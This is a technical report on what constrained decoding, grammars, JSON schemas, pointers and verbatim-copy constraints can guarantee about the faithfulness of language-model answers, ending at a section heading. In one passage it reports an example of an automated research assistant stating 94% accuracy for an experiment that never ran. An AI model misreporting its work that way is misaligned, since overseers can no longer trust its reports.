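# What constrained decoding and structured sources can guarantee about the faithfulness of AI answers

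## Faithfulness, and what it means to guarantee it

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Many organisations use these models to answer questions about material that must be reported accurately, such as contracts, medical guidelines or sales records. The models often report it accurately, but they can also add, drop or alter details, and the altered text reads as fluently as the rest. Engineers can restrict the model by forcing its output into a fixed format, accepting only quotations copied from a source, or having it write a database query or a program and taking the answer from the result. Each restriction rules out some errors completely but does not prevent others.

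### Why a model can depart from its source

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole sequence is therefore a product, which *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) gives as:

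p̂(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = ∏ᵢ p̂(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. A source document that accompanies the question is part of that earlier text. It changes how likely different continuations are, but the formula does not rule out tokens that the document fails to support. Constrained decoding intervenes at this point by blocking tokens that would break a formal rule. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026), a guide for life scientists, describes the model as predicting plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts.

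A model's prediction draws on both the text in front of it and what training has stored in its weights. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a factual question that follows the statement "The capital of France is London". *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Sun and colleagues, describes two mechanisms that can lead a model to favor stored knowledge over the supplied text. Some attention heads, the components that carry information forward from earlier tokens, can fail to retain information from the text, or the feed-forward modules, another part of the network, can overwrite it with stored knowledge.

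How often this happens depends on the text. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models tended to stick to what they had memorised. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts that Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that crude substitutions had caused much of this effect, and that models readily followed contradictory text if it was coherent. In tests reported in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a single supplied source in 94% to 100% of cases.

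Those rates are high for an easy situation, in which the source contains an answer. Joren and colleagues found that when the source does not contain enough information, strong models often invent an answer instead of declining, and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* reports the same. Cheng and colleagues found that, across six models, adding an unrelated passage made models abandon their trained answer in over 60% of cases. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes some departures from the source to alignment training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour. It argues that this training can lead a model to silently override the task of reporting a document faithfully.

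### Three senses of faithfulness

Take an invented company that keeps its sales in a table named sales, with amounts in thousands of dollars:

| region | quarter | gross | refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2026-Q2 | 120 | 10 |
| North | 2026-Q3 | 150 | 45 |
| South | 2026-Q3 | 90 | unknown |

The quarter labels follow the calendar, so 2026-Q3 runs from July to September. The company's fiscal year starts on 1 April, which makes July to September its second fiscal quarter. Net sales are gross sales minus refunds.

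Writers on language models have used "faithful" or related terms for three things: agreement with a source, truth about the world, and an honest account of how the answer was produced. Suppose a user asks an assistant for net sales in the North in 2026-Q3, and it answers $105,000, which agrees with the sales table. If a clerk entered refunds as $45,000 when they were really $54,000, the true figure is $96,000, so the answer matches its source but is false about the world. If the assistant also says "I calculated this from the sales table" when it produced the number without consulting the table, its account of the process is untrue, even though the figure still agrees with the source.

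In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally define the first two. They split an answer into claims and compare each with a set of reference answers. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if any of its claims lacks enough evidence in the reference answers. Under the factual criterion, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference answers or gets a specific fact wrong, such as a date, name or number.

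The faithfulness and factual criteria agree when a correct answer adds nothing, when it adds a false detail, and when an answer contradicts the reference. They differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks, which is an error under the faithfulness criterion but not under the factual one. Both definitions assume the reference is correct. That assumption suits quiz questions, but it doesn't cover the clerk's typing error, where the source is wrong.

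Measurements depend on whether judges assess faithfulness or factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then asked several language models to label the same answers. For most combinations of judging model and answering model, the judge agreed more with the human labels when its instructions asked for factual correctness instead of faithfulness. A published "hallucination rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows which criterion was used. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word once referred to output not grounded in the input but now covers anything factually wrong.

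Terms for evidence are also unsettled. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers and counts 300 evaluation metrics. It uses "citation" for markers that point to a source, "attribution" for the broader linking of text to the material it is based on, and "quotation" for excerpts embedded in the answer.

In this report, an answer is faithful if its source, or the result of a query or program, supports every claim in it. A faithful answer can still be false if the source is wrong.

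An honest account of how an answer was produced needs separate treatment, because the model's own description is weak evidence of what happened. Kim and Ailamaki (2026), in *Confining Nondeterminism*, call a model's text an unreliable report of what the model did or knows. Their example is an automated research assistant that reports 94% accuracy for an experiment when no evaluation ran. Giving the assistant tools does not fix this, because it can run the evaluation and still report a different figure. A log kept by ordinary software is better evidence, because it can establish which query ran and what it returned, though not why the model wrote that query.

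### Guarantees and success rates

A guarantee by construction is a statement that if assumptions A₁ to Aₖ hold, then every output of the system has property P. Suppose a program, and not the model, copies each figure in an answer from a cell of the sales table. Then every figure matches some cell, whatever the model does, provided that the lookup code is correct, that nobody changes the table in between, and that no figure can reach the reader by another route. The lookup code is a trusted component, meaning that the guarantee holds only if the code works. The guarantee is also narrow, because copying the South's gross sales into a sentence about the North would satisfy it.

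A success rate, unlike a guarantee, gives the share of a sample of outputs that had a property, according to one way of judging. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, shows how much the rate can depend on the judging. Given the right passage, a large Qwen model hallucinated in between 0.97% and 3.71% of 2,989 answers, depending on the prompt. A second method put the same model's rate at 96.0%, the worst of the models compared, because it wrote the longest answers. Rates are still necessary because many properties that matter to readers have no construction that enforces them. But a reader can't tell from a 99% success rate on past questions which future answers will be wrong.

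Databases are the standard example of software that people trust because of how it is built. Kim and Ailamaki point out that even a database has an error-prone part, the query optimiser, which chooses how to compute a result. A bad choice makes the query slower but doesn't change the result, because the optimiser can only choose among equivalent rewritings of the same query. They propose to confine a language model in a similar way. The model may write code or edit a plan, but deterministic software runs it, and a result enters the project's record only if an execution produced it. Asking a model to check itself or to answer many times can make a correct result more likely, but they argue that it never bounds the error.

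Their proposal is a design, and they have not yet described a prototype. The comparison with the optimiser holds only in part, because two database queries that a model might write for the same English question need not be equivalent. Kim and Ailamaki accept that the model can still be wrong about what to try next, and in a system that answers questions, choosing the wrong query gives a wrong answer.

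Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination is not inevitable, contrary to a common view. They give the example of a very simple system that does not hallucinate, built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers a fixed set of questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", works out well-formed sums such as "3+8", and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

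An ordinary model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to imitate a large body of text, cannot match this. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible strings into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from true training text and half are random errors, and classify an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. If *err* is the probability that the model generates an error, and *m* the share of test items that this rule misclassifies, then:

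*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The factor of two arises because a false string that passes as valid has a weight of 1/(2|*E*|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability that the model gives to the strings above the threshold and their real share of the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, so where facts follow no pattern and *m* is large, the model must make errors. In the paper's example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The database with a calculator escapes the bound because it isn't built to imitate the distribution of text, so its δ is large.

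The escape works only if the stored answers are right and the software matches each question to the correct entry, which is trivial for a fixed list of questions and hard for free English. Kalai and colleagues set aside a related difficulty that they call latent context. For example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, the model answers about mobile phones, and nothing in the prompt or the response reveals the error.

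The system must also decline everything outside its store, but models learn to guess. Guessing is always the better policy on a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues note that this applies equally to models that can search. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of them and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong, with nearly the same share of correct answers (22% and 24%). Declining more often greatly reduced errors, but more than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini did give were still false (26 of every 48). Its declining was also a trained tendency, whereas the database declines because it has no other output available.

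### Interpretation, execution and wording

A system that answers from data works in three steps. The interpretation step turns a question in plain language into a query, program or formula. The execution step runs it with ordinary deterministic software. The wording step turns the result into the sentence the user reads.

If a user asks "What were net sales in the North in Q2?", a model might write a query that takes the row labelled 2026-Q2 and subtracts refunds from gross sales. The database computes 120 − 10 = 110, and the wording step produces "Net sales in the North were $110,000 in Q2." If the user works with fiscal quarters, the right row was 2026-Q3 and the right answer was $105,000. The database ran the query correctly, so running it again would still return 110.

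Wording can fail even when the other two steps have succeeded. A model that receives the number 110 may write "$110 million", or add that sales were weak because of a price rise that appears nowhere in the table. A fixed sentence template avoids both errors. Proof-carrying numbers, a scheme in which software checks each displayed figure against a record, avoid errors only in the figures.

When the source is a document, the model tends to read a passage and write the answer in a single step. Designers can separate reading from writing by having the model choose a passage and software copy it. They can enforce more properties when deterministic software handles more of the work.

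### A ladder of properties

The table below lists properties a user might want in an answer, ordered roughly from those software can establish by itself to those that require knowledge from outside the system.

| Property | Meaning | Can software check it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | The output belongs to the set of strings that a grammar describes | Yes, given the grammar |
| Source exists | The document, table or row that the answer cites is in the collection | Yes, by looking it up |
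| Quotation verbatim | The quoted words match the source character for character | Yes, given a fixed copy of the source |
| Value matches the record | A figure equals the cell or result it refers to | Yes, once the system ties the figure to a cell and fixes the rules for units and rounding |
| Computation correct | The result follows from the data and the query, as 105 follows from 150 − 45 | Yes, by running the query on software that the designer trusts |
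| Claim supported | The cited passage is enough to establish every part of the claim | Only where claim and source are both in a formal language |
| Question understood | The query or chosen passage addresses what the user meant | No |
| Nothing relevant omitted | The answer leaves out nothing that would change the reader's conclusion | Only against a complete list of what counts as relevant |
| Source true | The source describes the world correctly | No |

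These properties are largely independent. A quotation can be verbatim but fail to support the claim next to it, and a computation can be correct but answer the wrong question. A designer who guarantees one property therefore still has to say what happens with the others.

It is hard to check exactly whether a source supports a sentence, because ordinary sentences have no agreed formal meaning. Software can establish that 105 is less than 110, but whether the table supports "the North had a disappointing summer" is a judgement, and a second language model making that judgement will make some errors too. Checking whether a query matches what the user meant is harder still, because the user's intention is not stored anywhere for software to compare it with. The system can show its interpretation ("fiscal Q2, July to September") and ask the user to confirm it, but then the user is doing the checking.

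Omission needs its own row because a system that says nothing still counts as faithful when faithfulness means saying only what the source supports. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found that such scores reward models for leaving things out, and that the ranking of models changes once the score also counts how many of the relevant facts each one reports. This count was possible because the paper had a complete list of the facts. The sales table allows something similar for a narrow question, since software can return every row for 2026-Q3. But software cannot decide whether a reader comparing the two regions' gross sales needs to be told that the South's refunds are unknown.

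To check whether the source is true, software could compare the 45 in the table with a second record, such as the bank's list of refunds paid. If the two didn't match, someone would still have to find out which was wrong.

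## Restricting the form of the output with a grammar

A program that receives a model's answer usually needs it in a fixed format. The most common is JSON, which stores data as named fields, and a single missing bracket can make the program fail. Constrained decoding prevents such errors by blocking the tokens that would cause them. The designer describes the format in a grammar or, more often, in a JSON Schema, which lists the fields an answer may have and the type of each value. The method enforces only the format, but it can still affect whether the answer is faithful because the format limits which statements the model can make.

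### How masking works

Suppose the sales assistant must answer with one whole number in a field, as in `{"net_sales": 110}`. The software goes through these steps:

1. It compiles the schema into a grammar and sets up a parser, a program that reads text from left to right and tracks which grammar rules are still open.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as usual, and the software works out which of these tokens can still lead to a valid string.
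3. The software masks the other tokens, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, scaling them up so that they again sum to one.
5. It samples a token from the result, appends it to the text and advances the parser.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it samples the end token, which the mask allows only when the text so far is already a complete valid string.

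Let *L* be the set of all strings that the grammar accepts, *V* the vocabulary and *x* the text so far. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the set of valid next tokens as:

c(x) = { v ∈ V : there is a string y such that xvy ∈ L }

If p(v | x) is the model's own probability for token *v*, then the masked distribution, as Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give it, is:

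q(v | x) = p(v | x) / Σ p(t | x), summing over all t in c(x), if v is in c(x), and 0 otherwise

For example, after `{"net_sales": ` the model might give a probability of 0.40 to the token 110, 0.10 to 105, 0.30 to a quotation mark (the start of a text value such as "$110,000") and 0.20 to the word "about". The schema requires a whole number, so the software blocks the last two tokens and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.50, which gives 0.80 for 110 and 0.20 for 105. The grammar accepts both numbers because it contains no information about the sales table.

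Working out the valid tokens is the hardest step. Tokens do not line up with the units of a grammar. One token may contain a closing bracket and a line break, and another only the first letters of a column name. The software therefore needs a lexer, which groups characters into units such as names and numbers, as well as the parser, which tracks how those units nest. Testing every token is slow when the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3, or 262,000, as in Gemma 3, so engineers do much of the work in advance. Li and colleagues prove that a simple automaton can decide whether a token is acceptable by reading the parser's stack, its record of open structures. They combine the automata for all tokens beforehand, so a single pass over the stack produces the whole mask.

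### The guarantee and its conditions

Masking guarantees that every output ending with the end token belongs to *L*, because that token is available only when the text is already valid. At least one valid string exists at the start, and each step adds only a token that leaves some valid completion possible. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model.

The grammar's guarantee assumes that generation finishes. Systems limit the number of tokens in an answer, and the limit can cut the text off at `{"net_sales": 11` when the true value is 110. If another program then adds the missing bracket, the result is valid JSON with the wrong number. Generation can also continue without making progress. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Structured outputs* describes this for JSON mode, an older feature that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. If the prompt doesn't ask for JSON,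 the model may produce nothing but spaces until it reaches the token limit, because JSON allows any number of spaces between its elements.

The guarantee depends on the grammar engine being correct, and some engines take shortcuts. Li and colleagues note that Syncode, a widely used engine, checks only the first two grammar units that a token produces, which saves time but lets some invalid tokens through.

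The grammar must also match what its designer intended. In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite short programs in a small invented language. One model, constrained by a grammar for that language, wrote an English sentence that began "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program". The sentence was a valid program because the grammar treats a row of names as a series of function calls.

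Diffusion language models need a different check because they fill gaps anywhere in the text instead of writing from left to right. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) describes a method that tests, after each proposed token, whether the remaining gaps could be filled to produce a valid string. The method guarantees valid output unless the model times out, but the test assumes that a gap can hold text of any length, which a real model may not allow. If the software rejects 100 proposals in a row, it inserts a valid completion built from the grammar. This keeps the output well formed, but in a system that answers from data, that completion could fill a field with a value that neither the model nor the source supplied.

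### Sound and complete constraints

Nagy and colleagues call the component that checks partial text a monitor, and they use two terms from logic to describe how it can go wrong. A monitor is sound if every partial text it accepts can still become a valid output, and complete if it accepts every partial text that can. For ordinary grammars, engineers can build monitors that are both sound and complete.

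An unsound monitor lets the model begin an output that has no valid ending, which wastes time but need not produce an invalid answer. Nagy and colleagues prove that even with an unsound monitor, every returned output satisfies the constraint as long as a correct test checks the complete text first. A designer who doubts the grammar engine can therefore restore the guarantee by running an ordinary validator on the finished output and rejecting whatever fails.

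An incomplete monitor blocks valid answers, which is harder to notice because the model then writes something else that passes every check. A grammar that is too narrow has the same effect. If the net_sales field accepts only non-negative numbers, the assistant cannot give the correct figure for a quarter in which refunds exceeded sales.

Restricting a model's output with a grammar can reduce the number of programs that compile. Nagy and colleagues gave models 72 programming tasks in TypeScript, a common programming language, at five randomness settings, for a total of 360 attempts per model. CodeLlama-13B, an older and fairly small model, produced code that compiled in 259 attempts without constraints and in 236 with a grammar. The grammar covered only part of TypeScript, and the researchers suggest that it blocked programs that would have compiled.

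### From syntax to types and column names

A grammar can require a database query to follow the correct syntax. If software generates the grammar from the database's list of columns, the grammar can also rule out columns that do not exist, for example by allowing only the column names region, quarter, gross and refunds. However, it may still allow errors that depend on other parts of the query. A query that combines two tables may look for a column in the table that lacks it, or a query may subtract region from gross, which is an error because region holds text.

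Nagy and colleagues' system, ChopChop, enforces rules of this kind. It treats a partial text as the set of all programs that could begin with it, removes those that break the rules, and checks whether any remain. In the paper's introductory example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", ChopChop blocks a plus sign, because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum. It allows another 2, because the text could still become "1+221".

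With type rules added to the grammar, CodeLlama-13B produced code that compiled in 319 of 360 attempts. Nagy and colleagues note that no checker for this problem can be both sound and complete. Theirs is complete, so it allows every well-typed program but sometimes lets the model continue code that can't be validly finished. In one test without the type rules, the model declared a value constant and then tried to change it several lines later. The type rules would have blocked the change but not the declaration that caused the problem. When the rules block a model this way, it often can't recover and writes comments or blank lines until time runs out. The user then gets no program, which is safer than a wrong one.

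*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules separate from the software that checks them. It attaches information to each part of a program, including a table of the names declared so far and their types. A rule can look up a name in this table and mark the program invalid if the name is missing or has the wrong type. The same mechanism could reject a database query that uses a net_sales column when the sales table has none. The system translates the rules into logical formulas and uses a solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy them, to check whether any valid completion exists.

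The guarantee then depends on the solver. Maghera and colleagues prove their method sound and complete assuming the solver always answers correctly, but in their tests on C programs, between 21.7% and 25.4% of its queries timed out after five seconds. When this happens, a system can conservatively reject the token, which keeps the output safe but may block valid programs, or speculatively accept it and rely on a later check. Maghera and colleagues used the speculative setting in their tests, and they report solver timings and worked examples but not how many finished programs were safe. They also warn that people easily make mistakes when writing such rules by hand.

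Even with rules on types and names, the model still chooses the query. If a user asks for net sales and the model writes a query for gross sales, the query passes those rules because it uses real columns of the right type.

### How masking changes the model's preferences

The mask tests whether a valid ending is possible but doesn't account for how likely the model is to write one, so it can change which valid answer the model gives.

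Suppose a user asks for net sales in the South in 2026-Q3. The table gives gross sales of 90 and marks refunds as unknown, so the right answer is that net sales are not available. The designer's grammar allows only a whole number or the words "not available". Without the grammar, the model would usually write "90 before refunds, which are unknown", a faithful answer that the grammar does not accept. The numbers below are invented:

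| First token | Model's probability | Share of continuations that are valid | Probability under masking | Model's own probability among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "90" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 / 0.099 ≈ 0.09 |
| B: "not" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91 |

Both first tokens can lead to a valid string, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities, and the model starts with "90" in 90% of cases. Every output is well formed, but the grammar blocks the explanation that the model would have added after "90", so a careful statement becomes a false report that net sales were 90. If the model wrote freely and the software kept only the valid answers, 91% of them would be "not available".

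The distribution in the last column is the model's own, restricted to valid strings:

p(x | L) = p(x) / Σ p(x′), summing over all x′ in L, if x is in L, and 0 otherwise

To generate from it one token at a time, the software would have to weight each token by its prospects:

p(v | x, L) ∝ p(v | x) · P(L | xv)

P(L | xv) is the probability that the model, continuing without constraints after *v*, completes a valid string. Ordinary masking in effect treats any nonzero value of this probability as 1. Computing it exactly would require summing over all possible continuations, which is not feasible. Software could instead generate complete answers and discard the invalid ones, but in the example only 9.9% of attempts would succeed, and no fixed number of attempts guarantees a valid answer.

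Grammar-aligned decoding aims to satisfy the grammar while preserving the model's own distribution over valid strings. Park and colleagues proposed a method for this, called ASAp, in a 2024 paper. As Özgü and colleagues describe it, ASAp records the dead ends it reaches while sampling and makes later samples less likely to reach them. It repeats this work for every request. On one full grammar for database queries, it took about 84 minutes to produce one sample.

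SHIM, Özgü and colleagues' method, estimates the missing factor in advance. For each grammar, it generates 1,000 outputs without constraints and labels every token by whether the finished output was valid. It then trains a small statistical model to predict that label from the candidate token and the current states of the parser and lexer. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction and renormalises. The mask still blocks the same tokens, so the original guarantee holds.

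The tests used Mistral-7B, a small model, and measured KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, the simpler version of SHIM matched or beat plain masking on 12. It took an average of 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp. The evidence on database queries is thin because Özgü and colleagues tried only four. Plain masking remained best on the one that combined tables.

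SHIM also cannot adjust its correction to the particular source, which matters for faithfulness. The parser's state after "90" is the same whether the table gives the refunds or marks them as unknown, so the correction reflects how often the model adds an explanation on average. Even a perfect correction would only restore the model's original probabilities, including any that favor a wrong figure. In the sales example, it would be simpler to change the format so that the model can write its explanation.

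### Making "unknown" a legal answer

A format can also rule out every true answer. Suppose a schema for the sales table has a required field called refunds that accepts only whole numbers. For the South in 2026-Q3, the model might put 95% of its probability on "unknown", 4% on 0 and 1% on 10. The mask removes "unknown", and renormalising raises 0 to 80% and 10 to 20%. The source supports neither number. If the next program subtracts refunds of 0 from gross sales of 90, it reports net sales of 90 with no sign that a figure was missing.

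OpenAI's documentation warns that a model can hallucinate in trying to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to it. According to the same page, designers must mark every field as required, but they can let the model leave a value out by allowing the field to hold either a number or null, JSON's marker for an absent value.

A field that allows null as a type can still exclude it if the field also has an enum, JSON Schema's term for a list of permitted values. Under the standard rules of JSON Schema, a value must match both the type and the enum, so the enum must include null too. The documentation's own example allows null as a type but lists only "F" and "C" as values, which excludes null under these rules.

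Null also hides why a value is missing. The sales table marks the South's refunds as unknown, but it has no row at all for the South in 2026-Q2, and a reader may need to know the difference. A schema can offer a separate option for each case:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "refunds": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["stated"]},
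            "amount": {"type": "integer"}
          },
          "required": ["status", "amount"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["marked_unknown", "no_such_row"]
            }
          },
          "required": ["status"],
          "additionalProperties": false
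        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["refunds"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Under this schema, the model can give an amount only after writing that the source states one. The order matters because each token depends on those before it. If the amount came first, the model might choose the status to fit the number it had already written. OpenAI keeps fields in the order of the schema. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's system puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional status field would come after a required amount.

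Options of this kind make the grammar larger. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields in a request and at most 16 fields with alternative types, such as a number or null. It advises designers who reach these limits to make fields required and have the model supply a reasonable default. That works for a setting such as the unit of temperature, but a default for a figure from a source is an invented value. A required list is a better way to keep the grammar small, because the list can be empty. Designers can also split a long form into several requests.

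The model might not abstain even when the grammar allows it to, so the prompt should explain when each status applies. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values or a particular sentence when the input does not fit the task. The schema has to permit these responses, so a field that may need to hold a sentence cannot be restricted to whole numbers.

### What the main providers promise

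OpenAI states that its Structured Outputs feature ensures that the model's responses always follow the schema. Its original announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, makes this conditional on the model not refusing the request and nothing interrupting the response. The documentation tells developers to check for refusals and interruptions. Google's *Structured outputs* says that developers can configure Gemini models to follow a schema and describes the results as predictable and type-safe.

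Anthropic lists "always valid" among the benefits of its feature, but later on the page it limits the guarantee to "most cases". A refusal takes precedence over the schema, and a response that reaches the token limit may be incomplete. The model may also change the capitalization of a permitted value, returning "Conversation Topic 3" when the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", and the response completes normally without an error. A program that uses the value to look up a row could then fail to find it. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing such values. Lower-case labels without spaces, such as no_such_row above, also make the problem less likely, because the change typically affects a letter after a space.

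The two companies also support different parts of JSON Schema:

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | None, but a field can allow null | Up to 24 per request |
| Fields with alternative types | Allowed, but not at the top level | Up to 16 per request |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Supported, except in fine-tuned models | Not supported during generation |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Supported | Not supported |

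If a schema sets a minimum of 100, most of Anthropic's helper libraries remove that rule before sending the schema and mention it in the field's description instead. The model can then still write 50, which constrained decoding would have prevented if it had enforced the minimum. Some of these libraries check the finished response against the original schema and raise an error if the value is too low. Without that check, the minimum is only an instruction that the model may ignore, so a designer cannot claim that the output will respect it.

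A system that fails closed checks why generation stopped, looks for a refusal, and validates the text against the original schema before any other program uses it. These checks do not test whether the values are true. OpenAI notes that structured outputs can still contain mistakes, and its sample weather schema accepts any temperature from −130 to 130.

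## Forcing quotations to match the source word for word

A JSON schema can require an answer to have a quotation field, but it lets the model put any text in that field. To guarantee that a quotation is verbatim, software has to compare the output with the source or copy the words itself.

Models make copying errors even when the text is in their input. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and program code, as well as random strings that resemble security keys. They found two typical errors. A model may drift, replacing a word in the middle of the passage with a plausible alternative, or it may overrun, copying past where the passage should end.

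Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on, CopyGen, to decide when to start copying, how far to go and when to stop. For each candidate source token *x*, it compares the model's score for that token with the best competing score:

Δ = o[x] − max o[v], over all tokens *v* other than *x*

Copy-constrained decoding uses an add-on that learns to correct the margin Δ when it is near zero, where copying errors cluster. Correctly copied tokens usually have a large positive margin. Across three models and four tasks, the add-on raised the share of exact copies by about 35% relative to the same models without it. However, the method does not guarantee a verbatim copy. It uses learned estimates to determine when to start and stop copying, and when the add-on accepts no source token, the model generates one that may not match the source.

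### Why a fixed grammar cannot require copying

If the output must repeat a source *w*, then source and output together form the string *ww*. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) points out that the set of all such strings is a textbook example of a language that no context-free grammar can describe. Structured-output tools typically use context-free grammars for JSON. A parser for such a grammar can reach only the most recent entry on its stack. This suits brackets, because the last one to open must be the first to close. But a parser that stores the letters a, b, c gets them back as c, b, a, so it can check that the output is the source in reverse order but not that it is an exact copy.

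The limit applies to a grammar that has to work for every source. Any one source contains a finite number of passages, so software can build a constraint that allows only those.

Štulc and Drchal asked models to select spans of a text and return them as a JSON list, each with a few surrounding words copied from the text so that software could find it. On average, 8.5% of the spans came with surrounding words that did not occur in the text. Even when a grammar engine enforced the JSON format, the figure was 9.2%.

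A designer can bring the source into the process in several ways:

| Design | What the model writes | What software does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained copying | The quotation, token by token | Blocks tokens that do not continue the source | The model reaches the token limit before it finishes |
| Pointer | A line number, sentence number or range | Looks up the text and inserts it | A valid pointer leads to the wrong passage |
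| Alignment afterwards | A quotation, without constraints | Searches the source for the closest passage and displays that | No passage is close enough, or the correction hides a misreading |

### Copying with a cursor

In constrained tagging, Štulc and Drchal's method, the model reproduces the whole source and marks the spans it selects. Asked for revenue in the North, it might write:

```
Revenue in the North rose to <SPAN><LABEL>ANSWER</LABEL>150</SPAN> in the third quarter, before refunds.
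```

For a source *x*, a valid output *y* must satisfy strip(*y*) = *x*, where strip removes the tags. Every label must also come from a given list.

The software keeps a cursor, which is its current position *i* in the source. At each step, it allows these tokens and masks the rest:

{ v ∈ V : the source from position *i* onwards begins with *v* } ∪ T

*T* contains the tokens that can start or continue a tag at this point. A state machine with four states determines *T* by tracking, for example, whether the model is copying plain text or is partway through a tag. After each token, the software advances the cursor past any source text the token contained. The model can produce the end token only when the cursor has reached the end of the source.

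The software uses a trie to find the tokens that continue the source. A trie is a tree in which each path from the root spells out a token. The software follows the upcoming source text down the tree and collects every token on the way. For "rose", it might collect "r", "ro" and "rose". The tree is built from bytes, the units in which computers store text, because a token may hold only part of a character such as Š. A span can therefore begin or end inside a word. In one of the test datasets, which covers machine translation, 22% of the marked errors do.

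If "150" appears twice, the cursor also identifies which occurrence the model marked. Štulc and Drchal contrast this with LogitMatch, a method by Semin and colleagues in which the model writes only the selected text and the software restricts it to strings that occur in the source. LogitMatch cannot tell apart repeated occurrences of the same string.

The guarantee depends on small details of the software. Štulc and Drchal describe mistakes that produced plausible but wrong output without an error message. A tag could close in the middle of a character, leaving two invalid fragments. A "<" in the source could also be misread as the start of a tag, so the software now forbids tags at that position. The method first converts the source to a standard Unicode form, so the copy matches that form exactly but may differ from the original file.

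Štulc and Drchal tested six open-weight models on six datasets, including news sentences, legal passages and essays by language learners. Of 255,312 constrained generations, 56 (0.022%) failed to reproduce the source. All 56 were unfinished but contained no copying errors. Either the model never ended the unconstrained reasoning that may precede its answer, or it reached the 18,000-token limit while copying.

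The failure rate was much higher for long texts. About 2,400 of the generations used inputs made of 64 joined sentences, and these accounted for 46 of the 56 failures, a rate of about 1.9%. One model, Qwen3.8-27B with some reasoning, failed to complete 13.7% of these long inputs on a multilingual dataset. A designer applying the method to whole contracts should expect rates closer to these than to 0.022%.

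Without the constraint, the same prompts produced altered text in 34.6% of generations. Small models raise this average considerably. On the legal passages, gemma-4-E2B stopped after 32 tokens on average, and 99% of its outputs did not match the source. Stronger models copy more accurately and gain less from the constraint.

The remaining errors were in the model's choice of spans. Štulc and Drchal score this with F1, which combines the share of selected text that is correct with the share of correct text that the model selected, on a scale from 0 to 100. For gemma-4-E2B on news sentences, the constraint raised F1 from 11.3 to 56.4, because software can't locate any spans in an output that doesn't match its source. But the JSON-list method, which doesn't guarantee a match, did better on average on four of the six datasets and about equally well on the other two.

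Constrained tagging tends to select too much text. On the legal passages, its spans averaged 138 characters, compared with 63 for the correct answers, and 67% of them did not overlap a correct answer. Half of the questions in that dataset have no answer in the passage. Štulc and Drchal explain that a model copying the whole text has to decide whether to mark each candidate, and it errs toward marking. The method also missed the fewest correct spans, so it suits systems where a person reviews the selections. It requires access to the model's token scores, which rules out services that return only text.

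### Pointing instead of copying

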